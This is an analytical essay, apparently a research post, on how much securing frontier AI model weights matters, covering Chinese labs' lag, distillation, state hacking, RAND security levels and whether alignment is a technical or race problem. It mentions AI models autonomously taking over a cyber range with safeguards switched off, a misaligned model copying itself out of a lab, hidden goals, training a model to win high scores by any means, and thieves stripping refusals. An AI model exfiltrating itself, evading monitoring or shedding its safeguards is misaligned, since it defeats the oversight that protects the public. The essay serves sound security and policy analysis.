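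Estimates of how far Chinese models trail the US frontier depend on the measure. People argued over whether China had caught up after the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous writer scaling01 (2026) reported that a popular index weighted towards coding and everyday office tasks put Kimi K3 less than two months behind, while a preliminary ECI score put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. The article also projected from the trends that Chinese labs would match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, 8.6 to 11 months after its launch. Though only a forecast, this estimate is closest to what a theft would save, and its range widens to roughly seven to fourteen months once the uncertainty in the trends is included.

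An average can also hide a gap in the one ability that matters. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) contrasted this with the Chinese model Kimi K3, which ten weeks later rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks. Those benchmarks didn't measure hacking, but British and American government institutes tested it in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Given 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser, the best American models took full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In an attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the leading models, though it finished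 the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Kimi K3 therefore doesn't refute Amodei's estimate, though the estimate may still be too high or too low.

The studies even disagree about the trend. AISI found that the gap between open and closed models has narrowed, while the LessWrong study found that it has grown. Part of the reason is that AISI compared open models with closed ones from before the spring of 2026. It warned that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

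### Models that only the lab can use

All these measurements leave out unreleased models. The clearest evidence that such models exist is Anthropic's August 2026 report, which describes an unreleased "Model 2". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, it was noticeably better at many internal tasks than Mythos 5, Anthropic's top model at the time. Staff used both models heavily for coding, autonomous work, and generating data. The company had no plans to release Model 2 and described it as one of many exploratory versions.

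A thief inside Anthropic in August could have taken Model 2, which was better than anything the company sold, but it's hard to say how many months ahead it was. Anthropic reported that the improvement was smaller than the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year, and that its most concrete tests no longer register gains in ability.

Mythos Preview gives a rough idea of how long a lab has a model before releasing it. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of it from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company launched it on 7 April. That was also about three and a half months before the early June release of Fable 5, which scores about the same and which scaling01 thinks is probably a smaller model distilled from Mythos Preview. The February version may not have been identical to the one Anthropic launched, and one model is weak evidence for a general rule. The gap between internal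 access and release would grow if labs held back their strongest models for longer, as OpenAI was doing in August with its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities.

### How a lead shrinks without stolen weights

A lab can lose its lead without a theft, most simply when someone publishes a comparable model. Whether companies will do so is hard to predict. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) recounts that Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in 2024. Meta then appeared to back away from them, and later reportedly planned to offer open versions eventually. The Chinese company Baidu switched from closed to open models, citing DeepSeek's success. If Chinese labs stopped publishing their best models, criminals, unlike China, would fall further behind, and stolen weights would become more valuable to them.

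A follower can also distil the leader's model by training on its outputs. In a September 2026 advisory on distillation by Chinese companies, the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers, hid the origin of their requests by using middlemen known as "transfer stations", and spread the requests over many providers so that no single one would notice. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and conclude that it has made their development significantly faster and cheaper.

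According to the advisory, Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 37 days after Fable 5 came out, so if the accusation is right, a rival can gain some of a new model's ability through distillation in about five weeks. The advisory gives no estimate of how many months distillation saves overall, and some of its details are odd. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. Perhaps the agencies meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

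Epoch AI tentatively concluded that distillation lets a company reach broadly similar abilities with several times less computing power. Distilling R1 takes only about four billion tokens of text, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. But small models learn less from distillation. In DeepSeek's experiments, R1 scored 80% on a competition mathematics test, a distilled model with nearly as many active parameters scored 73%, and a very small one scored 29%. A distilled model may also do well only on the kinds of test its developer had in mind. To reason well across many settings, a model has to learn from its own trial and error, so the follower still has to do that training itself.

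Leaked ideas can also erase a lead. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that, for language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, a lab that missed two years of ideas would need eight times as much computing power for the same result, and stealing the ideas would remove that disadvantage. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways an attacker could get such ideas. The experts they consulted thought that recruiting insiders and exploiting careless staff were highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to the strongest states.

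Epoch AI expects ideas that spread through gossip, published papers and people changing jobs to erase less of a lead. It accepts that copying can be quick, since a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months. But ideas flow in both directions, so the leader benefits too. And a follower that learned everything on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train a model, while the leader kept advancing. A thief who takes a lab's secrets, however, gives it no ideas in return.

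Followers also do original work, and DeepSeek has developed several methods that make good use of scarce chips. But they lack computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Epoch doubts that cleverness, copying and distillation together can make up for a tenfold difference, and thinks the gap between America and China is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years. Astral Codex Ten expects open models to stay about six months behind, as they have for several years.

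This lowers the value of protecting a public model's weights. A lab that lets anyone pay to query its best model already exposes part of what a thief would take, so someone who worries about the lead should care about distillation as well as break-ins. But outsiders can't distil a model the lab hasn't released, so protecting that model's weights matters much more.

### What stolen weights add, and what the thief still lacks

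A thief who steals a model's weights gets all of its ability at once, without having to reproduce it through distillation, and can use the stolen model to train a smaller one that is cheaper to run.

How much the lead matters depends on the thief's motive. Someone who wants a model without safeguards, for weapons or surveillance, can already download an open one, so theft would gain them only the difference in ability. Banerjee imagines a government paying more than $100 million for stolen weights, but the buyer would gain only the same few months. Activists who believe in open models might publish the file, which would give everybody that ability months sooner. A state probably wouldn't, because publishing would expose the theft and harm its diplomatic relations. The developer could prove that the model was its own if it had trained it beforehand to respond to a secret phrase. If a misaligned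 model copied itself out of the lab, the size of the lead would hardly matter, because the danger would come from the model being unsupervised.

The lead matters most to a country that would use an unreleased model to speed up its own research. Banerjee also suspects that an attacker skilled enough to steal the weights would probably have taken many of the algorithmic secrets too. Such a thief would have the leader's best model and much of the knowledge needed to build the next one.

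Whoever stole a model would still need chips. Using the model to speed up research depends on running many copies at once, and training a successor takes even more computing power. Without that power, as Astral Codex Ten argues about open models, people can use a model but can't improve on it. China makes its own chips, and their specifications are getting closer to those of Western chips. But Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes their software as buggy and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for at least the next few years. They can train on Chinese chips when they have to, at a higher cost.

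Export controls make it harder for Chinese companies to get Western chips, though Epoch AI notes that they could still smuggle chips or rent computing power through the cloud.

Chip controls affect the value of security in two opposite ways. They slow the follower's own progress, so a theft would erase a larger lead and the follower has more reason to attempt one. But they also leave the follower less able to use what it steals. Which effect is larger depends on what the follower wants the model for. Even a country with few chips may find it worth stealing one copy of a model that can find flaws in software. Automating research at the leader's pace, however, requires something like the leader's data centres.

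### The thief's delay, with a worked example

A thief inside a lab's network can copy a model's weights on the day training ends, before most of the company's own staff have used the model. If the lab is the leader, the thief would then be level with it until its next model was ready. One reply to worries about theft is that a thief is always behind, because it can only copy finished models and the leader is by then training a better one. This is true of a thief who waits for a public release.

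The time a theft saves is roughly

internal gap + public gap − delay

The internal gap is how long the public frontier will take to match the stolen model. The public gap is how far the thief's best alternative trails the public frontier. The delay is the time between the end of training and the theft.

Security that only slows a thief down can protect much of a short lead. Suppose a lab's internal model is three months ahead of the public frontier, and the thief could otherwise use only open models. Open models trail that frontier by four months on Epoch AI's figure and by eight to ten months on the private-test figure, so a theft with no delay gains the thief seven months on the first figure and 11 to 13 on the second. If the thief needs three months to get the file out, the gains fall to four months and eight to ten months. If it takes seven months, the gain on Epoch's figure is zero.

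The three-month figure is an assumption, and adding the gaps also assumes steady progress. The thief may already have a model better than any open one. A Chinese lab with an unreleased model two months ahead of the best open one, for example, would gain two months less from the theft.

The dates for Mythos Preview give a similar result. Projections by scaling01 suggest that Chinese labs will need 8.6 to 11 months from its launch to match it. Staff first had access six weeks before the launch, so if the projections are right, a thief who copied the model then would have gained about ten to twelve months.

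A thief can keep up with the leading lab for as long as it can copy each new model. Banerjee suspects that an attacker might get only one chance, because the lab would tighten its security after noticing a theft, though a lab may never notice. A thief that loses access after copying one model starts to fall behind when the leader finishes the next, perhaps six months later, unless it has the chips to build its own successor.

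## Whether a lab can keep out a determined state

The skill of state hackers doesn't settle whether security work at a lab is worth doing, because that depends on how much the work lowers their chance of success. People who call lab security hopeless usually begin with how good these hackers are, and they are mostly right about that. But a lab could still cut a brilliant attacker's chance of success in half. Extra security could also add almost nothing against a mediocre attacker, because the attack would have failed anyway.

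Arguments about whether a lab can keep out a determined state tend to mix up beliefs about how capable state attackers are, how much they want the weights, and how much a given security programme would lower their chance of success. Only the last determines the value of the programme. The attackers' skill and motivation limit how large that reduction can be, since a programme can't remove more risk than there is.

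### Why both extremes lower the rank

For one attacker over a fixed period, a security programme lowers the chance of a theft by roughly

chance of an attempt × (chance it succeeds without the programme − chance it succeeds with it)

Suppose a top state is 90% likely to try to get past a lab's security within two years. The table shows what three people might then believe about the same programme. All the numbers are invented.

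| View | Success without the programme | Success with it | Fall in the chance of theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| States nearly always get in | 95% | 94% | 0.9 points |
| Security makes a large difference | 80% | 40% | 36 points |
| Ordinary security is nearly enough | 5% | 2% | 2.7 points |

People in the top and bottom rows could disagree strongly about China's hackers and still both give their money to something other than security. News of an impressive hack should make someone in the bottom row rank security higher, but it may persuade someone in the middle row to give up on it.

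The formula leaves out two effects that favour security. A state that expects to fail might not try, and security that only delays a theft can still protect part of a short lead.

### What states have managed to steal

In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish's main example is the F-35 fighter. The United States spent more than $50 billion on the aircraft's intellectual property and had a strong incentive to protect it, but China stole many of the plans and built a similar aircraft. Many companies worked on the project, so the attackers broke into some of the less secure ones and used that access to reach others.

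Chinese state hackers also stole 22 million records from the US government's personnel office, including the forms on which applicants for security clearances list their debts, relationships and foreign contacts. The CIA kept its staff records in a separate database, but China could still identify CIA officers posing as diplomats because their names were missing from the stolen records.

These cases show that a rich government can fail to protect something it values highly. They are weaker evidence about model weights, because the F-35 plans had to pass among many contractors, whereas a lab can keep a finished model in a few data centres. The public record is also biased towards thefts that succeeded and came to light, since people don't hear about the attempts that failed. Ladish points out that there is also a bias in the other direction, because most of the targets in leaked records of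 the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, never appeared in any public report of a hack.

A lab does resemble the F-35 project in relying on other companies. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post about the company's safety policy, argues that a lab's weights are no safer than the cloud companies whose machines hold them. Anthropic's deputy security chief replied that the company had dealt with this concern in May 2025 by excluding sophisticated insiders from the attackers the policy covers. The post's author took this to mean that Anthropic counts executives at its cloud providers as sophisticated insiders. That may settle whether Anthropic is keeping its promise, but a state could still recruit one of those executives.

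RAND describes the strongest class of attack as an operation with a budget of up to $1 billion, in which the equivalent of about a thousand experts work for years with skills well ahead of anything public. The attackers also have a state's legal cover and its access to communications networks. Very few operations are like this. Ladish thinks advanced states can break into almost any target but have to choose their targets because attacks are expensive. Finding an unknown software flaw can cost millions of dollars, and the attacker may not be able to keep using it, since the victim might notice the attack and the software's maker would then fix the flaw.

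Security can matter even if a lab isn't impenetrable. If a break-in takes several rare flaws and two years of work instead of one flaw and a month, some attackers will go elsewhere.

### How much states want the weights

The evidence that states want the weights is mostly indirect. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, lists a bug in an OpenAI meeting room and a Russian charged with stalking staff of the software company Palantir among the cases that drew Silicon Valley's attention to spying. Before its stock market listing in November 2026, Anthropic told investors that people had applied for jobs there under false identities and that it expected more to do so. It also warned that state-backed actors could pressure staff after they join.

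In September 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, as Martin (2026) reported in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*. Chen described the models as a danger to China. A spy chief who thinks a rival's model threatens his country's infrastructure has an obvious reason to want a copy, though Chen's remarks don't show that China plans to steal one.

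The cost of an attack may not deter a state. Brundage noted that Stuxnet, the cyberattack that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, reportedly cost around a billion dollars, and expected training runs to cost more than that soon. A state could then spend a billion dollars stealing a model and still pay less than it would to train one.

However, how much a state wants to steal a model depends on its alternatives. If its companies will match the model in seven months, or can distil much of the model's ability through ordinary accounts, the state may prefer to save its best undisclosed software flaws for a military target. An unreleased model that speeds up AI research would be much more tempting. It seems safer to plan for a serious attempt to steal that kind of model than to assume one for every model a lab trains.

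### What RAND found and where its experts split

Most of this argument still uses the framework from RAND's 2024 study, which lists 38 ways to attack a lab and steal its weights, and five classes of attacker. RAND included a method if there was evidence that someone had used it in a real attack, or if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely. In a few cases involving states, RAND had no public evidence and relied on several experts who said such attacks had happened. The experts then estimated how feasible each method would be for each class of attacker.

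The experts disagreed most about the top of the scale. Some thought the measures in SL3, the level that should stop criminal groups and ordinary insiders, would stop every attacker. Others thought no measures would stop the most capable states. These views are close to the bottom and top rows of the table above.

RAND's feasibility scores are rough averages, which can hide disagreement among the experts. If half the experts put an attack's chance of success at 10% and the other half put it at 90%, the average is 50%, which none of them believes. Most experts also commented on only a minority of the attack methods.

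More interviews might not settle whether a lab can keep out a determined state. Of the 32 experts interviewed, 14 worked at frontier AI companies and six were security specialists in government. People in government are most likely to know what the best intelligence agencies can do, but they often can't disclose it. No lab has operated at SL5, so nobody can check how often that level of security stops a top state.

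### The case that labs can protect the weights

Brundage's case against the "security doomers" starts by narrowing the goal to making it very hard to copy the weights of the few most capable models. He accepts that product plans, customer data and research ideas will sometimes leak, and he thinks many models don't need extreme protection.

The weights suit this aim because the file is huge and almost nobody needs to handle it directly. Customers send questions and receive answers, and most of a lab's researchers can work in much the same way. Even someone who wants to retrain a model can send the training data to a system that holds the weights, then use the new version through that system. A lab can therefore let thousands of people use a model without letting any of them copy it.

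The last step is to control what leaves the building. Equipment at both ends of each cable would let through only certain kinds of data, up to a daily limit, and anything else would trigger a review. Several people would have to approve any transfer of the weights. Guards would watch the data centre, nobody would go near the chips alone, and well-funded teams would keep trying to break in to test the security.

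Brundage's goal is to make stealing the weights cost much more than training a similar model, so that a sensible state would train its own, but Brundage doesn't claim that this would make theft impossible. The goal is much easier to meet than stopping every attack, though it gets harder as the thief's training costs rise. A state without enough chips can't train the model at any price, so it has no training cost to compare with the cost of theft.

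There are some precedents for protecting something dangerous or valuable that also has to be usable. Countries with nuclear weapons keep them ready for use as well as locked up, and no terrorist has set off a stolen one. Companies also protect the root keys that web browsers use to check whether a site is genuine, although a stolen key could be worth billions of dollars and billions of people depend on the system. But a root key is a tiny file that its owner can keep offline most of the time, while the weights of a working model sit in the memory of thousands of chips all day.

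The plan also depends on chips that protect the weights even inside a compromised machine, and the versions available in 2025 didn't work for production-size models. Brundage wants governments and philanthropists to pay for better chips, and for free software that any lab could use to give its staff access without exposing the weights.

Despite the F-35 story, Ladish called the problem "quite solvable". AI companies use very complicated systems, but experts already know a lot about securing each part, so the problem is mostly one of engineering and money. Ladish guessed that reaching SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget, and thought the companies' own incentives would get them to SL3 or perhaps SL4.

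### The case that state-proof security doesn't exist

"State-proof" needs a definition before anyone can argue about it. One demanding definition is that a top-priority Chinese operation would have an 80 to 90% chance of failing to steal the weights within two years. If the risk is the same each year, the operation would have a 5 to 11% chance of succeeding in any one year.

Sceptics with experience of high-assurance security think no lab will keep a determined state from stealing a file the lab is using. They think even RAND's SL5 measures would fall short, because they don't cover many standard techniques of human spying. They also distrust numbered security levels in general, because a company can perfectly enforce every rule a level requires and still lose the file through a gap in the rules.

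The sceptics also argue that companies are unlikely to agree to complete isolation from outside networks and full control over suppliers. Both measures might be necessary, but a lab that adopted them could hardly operate. In the sceptics' experience, a client asks for the highest level of protection, refuses it after hearing what it would take, and then installs something much weaker under the same name. They suspect that RAND's wording already leaves room for this, since it calls for a completely isolated network and then for strict limits on that network's outside connections.

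On this view, a lab that accepted the necessary restrictions would lose the lead to one that didn't. The sceptics think it makes more sense to prepare for the consequences of a theft, but they doubt that labs will do that either, because labs would have to admit that their defences will probably fail.

The argument about companies is the stronger of the two. Brundage accepts that a lab acting alone can't take every precaution, and Anthropic doubted in May 2026 that it could isolate its networks within one to two years. But what companies will accept could change, for example if the government required the same restrictions of every American lab. That would remove much of the fear of losing to a domestic competitor, though not to a foreign one.

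The claim about what is technically possible is harder to judge. Even if it's right, it rules out only an 80% chance of keeping the state out. A security programme that cut the attacker's chance of success from 90% to 60% would fall well short of that standard but still remove a third of the risk. To show that the work is worthless, someone has to argue that it would hardly lower the attacker's chance of success, and a list of past break-ins doesn't establish that.

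### Where the labs stand in late 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic are at SL3 or just below it, according to two people familiar with security reviews of the companies. Faisal (2026) recounts this *Financial Times* report of 4 December 2026 in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

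Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. That's a fair complaint about the rating's precision, because an outsider could miss the company's secret defences or holes that only an insider would know about.

Anthropic doesn't claim protection against states in its August 2026 risk report. It describes sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who chain together previously unknown software flaws, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. It also concedes that neither its own security nor any other frontier developer's is good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025.

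Anthropic uses its own scale, which is easy to confuse with RAND's. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how Anthropic implemented ASL-3, a standard in its safety policy meant to make the weights harder to steal and the model harder to misuse. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi complains that the company still protects its weights only to ASL-3, even though it now has the unreleased Model 2, whose theft would be "extremely bad". The company plans what it calls "moonshot" research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers.

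In February 2024, Ladish made an informed guess that most labs were between SL2 and SL3. If both estimates are about right, the leading labs have moved up less than one level in nearly three years. They have done a lot of work, but they also have more staff, suppliers and data centres to protect, and attackers have improved.

Much of the recent security work at labs concerns people. Constantin reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and put up turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices, and that Anthropic has recruited from American intelligence agencies for jobs that involve watching its own staff. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit the Superintelligence Lab's building. These measures make sense against a planted employee, but knowing whom the labs hired doesn't tell us how often the measures would catch one.

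Some break-ins in 2026 needed far less than a state's resources. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) describes how researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, got into OpenAI with Claude's help. Rao (2026) notes in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* that they were taking part in a bug-hunting programme. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in the spring, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get a key to its models and could use Mythos Preview for about two weeks.

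The contractors didn't take any weights, which fits Brundage's argument that a company can lose control over who uses a model without losing the weights. But the contractors may never have tried to take them, so this doesn't show that the weights would be safe from someone who did. An attacker who gets far enough into a lab to copy a model may also be able to tamper with it, so weak protection against theft suggests weak protection against tampering too.

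### Attacks are getting cheaper

RAND sorted attackers by their resources when skilled hacking still needed skilled people. In December 2026, AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, which casts doubt on whether it still does. A cyber range is a simulated network where people or AI models can practise attacks.

AISI had hardened this network and hadn't deliberately planted a way in. Both OpenAI models still took it over without human help in every run they completed, and did original security research to do so. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded, and no model had beaten even AISI's small, weakly defended network until Mythos Preview did in April.

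The test was easier than a real attack, so the result doesn't mean that anyone with $168 can steal a frontier model. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than intended. A real lab has people and software watching for intruders, and an attacker who triggers many alerts may not get a second try.

It does suggest that the skilled labour in an attack is becoming cheap. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) likewise found that, in real cases of misuse between December 2025 and August 2026, attackers who used AI could work faster and against more targets "with fewer resources". Those cases all involved Anthropic's weaker models, not Fable or Mythos, and include only attackers whom the company caught.

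This makes the security levels harder to maintain. If a criminal group can rent abilities that used to require a team of specialists, defences that were good enough for SL3 in 2024 may no longer stop the attackers SL3 is supposed to stop. A lab would have to keep improving its defences to stay at the same level. Labs do have the newest models first and can use them to find flaws in their own security. Stealing one of those models would remove that advantage, and the thief could run the model with its safeguards off, as in AISI's test.

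Cheap hacking helps an attacker find flaws in software, but it helps much less against a guard at the door, a rule that two people must approve a transfer, or a physical limit on how fast data can leave. So the AISI result is a reason to spend relatively more on barriers that don't depend on perfect code.

### What partial security buys

Even if the pessimists are right that a top state will get in whatever the lab does, security can still affect how many others get in. If five weaker groups, some criminal and some working for smaller states, each have an independent 20% chance of stealing the model, there is a 67% chance that at least one succeeds. Better security that cuts each group's chance to 2% lowers this to about 10%, even though it does nothing about the top state. These numbers are again invented, but having more attackers does raise the chance that at least one succeeds.

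Security that keeps out criminals and terrorists but not states could be most of what matters to someone who mainly fears a terrorist with a stolen model. It matters less to someone who fears losing a race to China, because it doesn't protect the lead over China. A theft by a state could also lead to others. If the state guards its copy badly, weaker groups can steal the model from it.

Partial security can sometimes stop a top state too. Ladish suggests, for example, that SL4 might be enough to protect a target that is number 400 on China's list. The leading labs probably rank much higher, but a smaller company, or a leading lab's older model, may not be worth one of the few top-priority operations.

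A lab can also protect some models much better than others. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends "differential security", in which a company identifies the internal models that pose more risk than its best public one and holds them to a stricter standard by default. An unreleased model is also easier to isolate because it doesn't have to serve customers. RAND assumes that a commercial model has to be available online at all times, which limits how far the lab can cut it off.

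Its users are the lab's own researchers, though, and they are the people whom strict security slows down.

### What strict security costs research

Security measures burden a lab more by hindering its research than through direct spending. If fewer people may use a model, fewer can contribute to the work, and if teams can't discuss their results, mistakes last longer. Brundage thinks a company couldn't accept a measure that halved the speed of its research, or that annoyed its researchers so much that they left for a competitor. Most measures are far less disruptive than that, but a lab that introduced all of them at once might come close. Mehta (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that Rosen, who wants the labs to do much more, also accepts that isolation and tighter access could slow model development.

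Strict security also slows safety research, though how much depends on the kind of work. A researcher can test whether a model lies by asking it questions, and strict security needn't get in the way. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, needs access to its internal calculations. Other experiments require altered copies of a frontier model. Zvi describes one in which Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue high scores by any means, to see how its behaviour would change elsewhere. Under strict rules, each such copy would be another set of weights to guard.

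Outsiders would probably lose the most if a lab admitted only vetted employees to its most sensitive systems. Anthropic let a staff member of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, look for holes in the system that monitors Anthropic's models, and they found several new ones. The restriction would make this kind of testing harder to arrange. University researchers can study open-weight models instead, but those are months behind the newest models and may not have the problems that matter most in them.

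If strict security slowed a lab's safety research by 20% for two years, the lab would lose about five months of safety work. Whether that would be worth it depends on how much the same measures lower the chance of theft. Nobody has measured how much they slow research or how much they reduce that chance. Strict security would also slow the work that makes models more capable, which some people would count as a benefit.

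A lab could reduce the loss by building tools that let safety researchers inspect and retrain a model inside the protected system. Some of the restrictions would also help with safety directly, since limiting outgoing data makes it harder for a misaligned model to copy itself out. A lab that builds the tools before tightening access would lose much less research than one that rushes to lock everything down after a theft.

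## Whether alignment is mainly a technical problem or a race problem

If a lab prevented all theft of its model, it would gain time and nobody else could run the model. Whether this would make AI safer depends on what now stops developers from making it safe.

The technical view holds that nobody knows how to make a very capable AI do what its developers intend, so even a careful developer would fail. More time helps only if somebody uses it to find a method that works. The race view holds that such methods already exist or that a serious effort would find them, and that the danger is that developers in a hurry won't use them. In that case, more time helps any developer willing to spend it on safety.

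### How hard the problem is and what safety costs

Few people hold either view in its pure form. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is fairly close to the race view. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and argues that the right choices by developers and governments can make the risks "very small". Two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he had called for slower progress in capabilities so that work on preventing the risks could keep up.

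In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) replies for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland argues that getting the risk that low would take many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead over China. The group doubts that anyone is a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even with AI doing some of the research.

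Amodei and Lifland both want AI development to slow down, so wanting more time doesn't put someone at either end of the range. They disagree about how much time is needed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls Amodei's position the operational excellence theory of alignment, meaning that competent work and moderate caution would be enough. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the practical problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's standards far too low. Mowshowitz had earlier stated the central question more neutrally, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), as whether Anthropic's approaches can solve the problems.

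Where someone stands depends on two quantities. One is how long it would take to find a method that works. The other is the safety tax, the extra time, money or performance that making a model safe costs its developer. Counting only time, a leader can make its model safe before a rival catches up if

time to find a method + time to apply it ≤ lead

Researchers can start alignment work before the dangerous model exists, so the relevant time is how long the remaining work takes once the model arrives. The table uses invented numbers to show three cases for a lab with a nine-month lead, assuming that a theft cuts the lead to zero.

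| Case | Time needed | With the lead | After a theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of reach | 5 years to find a method, 3 months to apply it | 54 months short | 63 months short |
| Possible but costly | 4 months to find, 3 months to apply | 2 months to spare | 7 months short |
| Cheap | Already found, 1 week to apply | Nearly 9 months to spare | 1 week short |

A problem can therefore be solvable but take longer than the nine months a leader has. Lifland's position roughly matches the top row, and Amodei's is closer to the middle row.

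A safety tax can also take the form of worse performance. If the safe version of a model is slower or less useful, customers may move to a rival that skipped the safety work. A developer with a lead can accept this disadvantage for a while.

Most people should probably assign some probability to each of the three cases. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), by Anthropic alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, uses a graph by his colleague Chris Olah that shows opinions about how hard alignment is as distributions instead of single points. Hubinger considers most current language models pretty well aligned but is still very worried about future ones, so one person can put today's models and a superintelligence in different rows.

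### What a theft changes in each case

If no one can align a superintelligence, a theft mostly adds another developer who will fail. Suppose each developer has a 90% chance of losing control of its superintelligence. With two independent developers, the chance that at least one loses control is 99%, so the second adds only nine percentage points. If each had a 30% chance, the second would raise the total from 30% to 51%. After a theft, the two developers' failures wouldn't be fully independent, because the stolen copy would have any hidden goals the leader's model has. The theft would therefore add less risk than in these examples, unless the thief is also more careless.

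Security is still useful in this case. If nobody can make such a model safe, the best hope is that nobody builds one until somebody can, and Lifland wants a pause in AI research followed by an international agreement. But a lab that pauses with a dangerous model on its servers achieves little if somebody can copy the model and continue developing it. Security would help keep the agreement effective, though the agreement itself would matter more.

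Security matters most if alignment is possible but takes extra time. In the middle row of the table, a theft turns a two-month surplus into a seven-month shortfall. Harjas (2026) argues in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* that the theft of an AI that can do research better than people would leave the American labs with no lead to use for safety work.

Paul Christiano, who led alignment work at OpenAI and helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, shares this worry. In an interview published by Patel (2026), he argues that labs should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect both their weights and their secrets. During an intelligence explosion, when AI is rapidly improving AI, a lab without this protection could lose a superintelligence to Chinese thieves. It would then be unable to slow down, even if it saw clear signs that its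 own models were going wrong.

The thief also decides whether to stop and do the safety work on its own copy. A government might, because it has good reasons to want an AI it can control. But a country that has just caught up with the United States may expect to fall behind again if it stops for seven months, and a criminal group probably wouldn't know how to do the work.

A partial exception is a follower that makes progress mainly by stealing. It has less to steal when the leader slows down, so the leader could slow down early without being overtaken. This no longer holds once the follower has stolen a model that can do AI research and has enough chips to run it.

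Even a completely secure lead may be too short for the safety work needed. Under one plan, a careful company with a lead of one to twelve months would stop making its models more capable once they could automate AI research, then use them for safety work until most of the lead was gone. The people behind the plan still think that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely result.

If aligning an AI takes little extra work, even thieves will do it, because an AI that ignores their instructions is no use to them. Careful developers could publish the method and expect rivals to adopt it. The remaining harm comes from what people do with obedient AI. A terrorist group could use a stolen model to help make a weapon, and a government could use one for surveillance or to gain military power over its neighbours. Easy alignment could make some of this worse by giving thieves a more reliable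 tool. Someone who expects alignment to be easy can still rank security high because they fear misuse or a change in who holds power, but their reasons will have little to do with giving the leading lab time for safety work.

### Which safeguards survive a theft

A thief who takes only a model's weights leaves behind the filters and other controls the lab runs around it, including programs that read its written reasoning or inspect its internal calculations. A state that feared losing control of its copy could build its own monitoring or steal the lab's too, but it might start using the model before the monitoring was ready.

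A stolen model keeps the behaviour its lab trained into it, at least at first. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found that some improvements in Claude's behaviour survived later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. That is encouraging for ordinary development, but the later training wasn't meant to undo the improvements, and a thief's training might be. One of the study's most effective datasets contained only three million tokens, so a thief could probably make a model behave worse with a similar amount of text.

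Thieves wouldn't want to undo all of a model's alignment training. Someone planning a cyberattack would remove the refusals but keep the training that stops the model from deceiving its user. It's hard to know how cleanly a thief could separate the two. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given identical alignment training could end up with different values if they had first learned from documents about different descriptions of their intended character. Retraining a stolen model might also change more than the thief intended.

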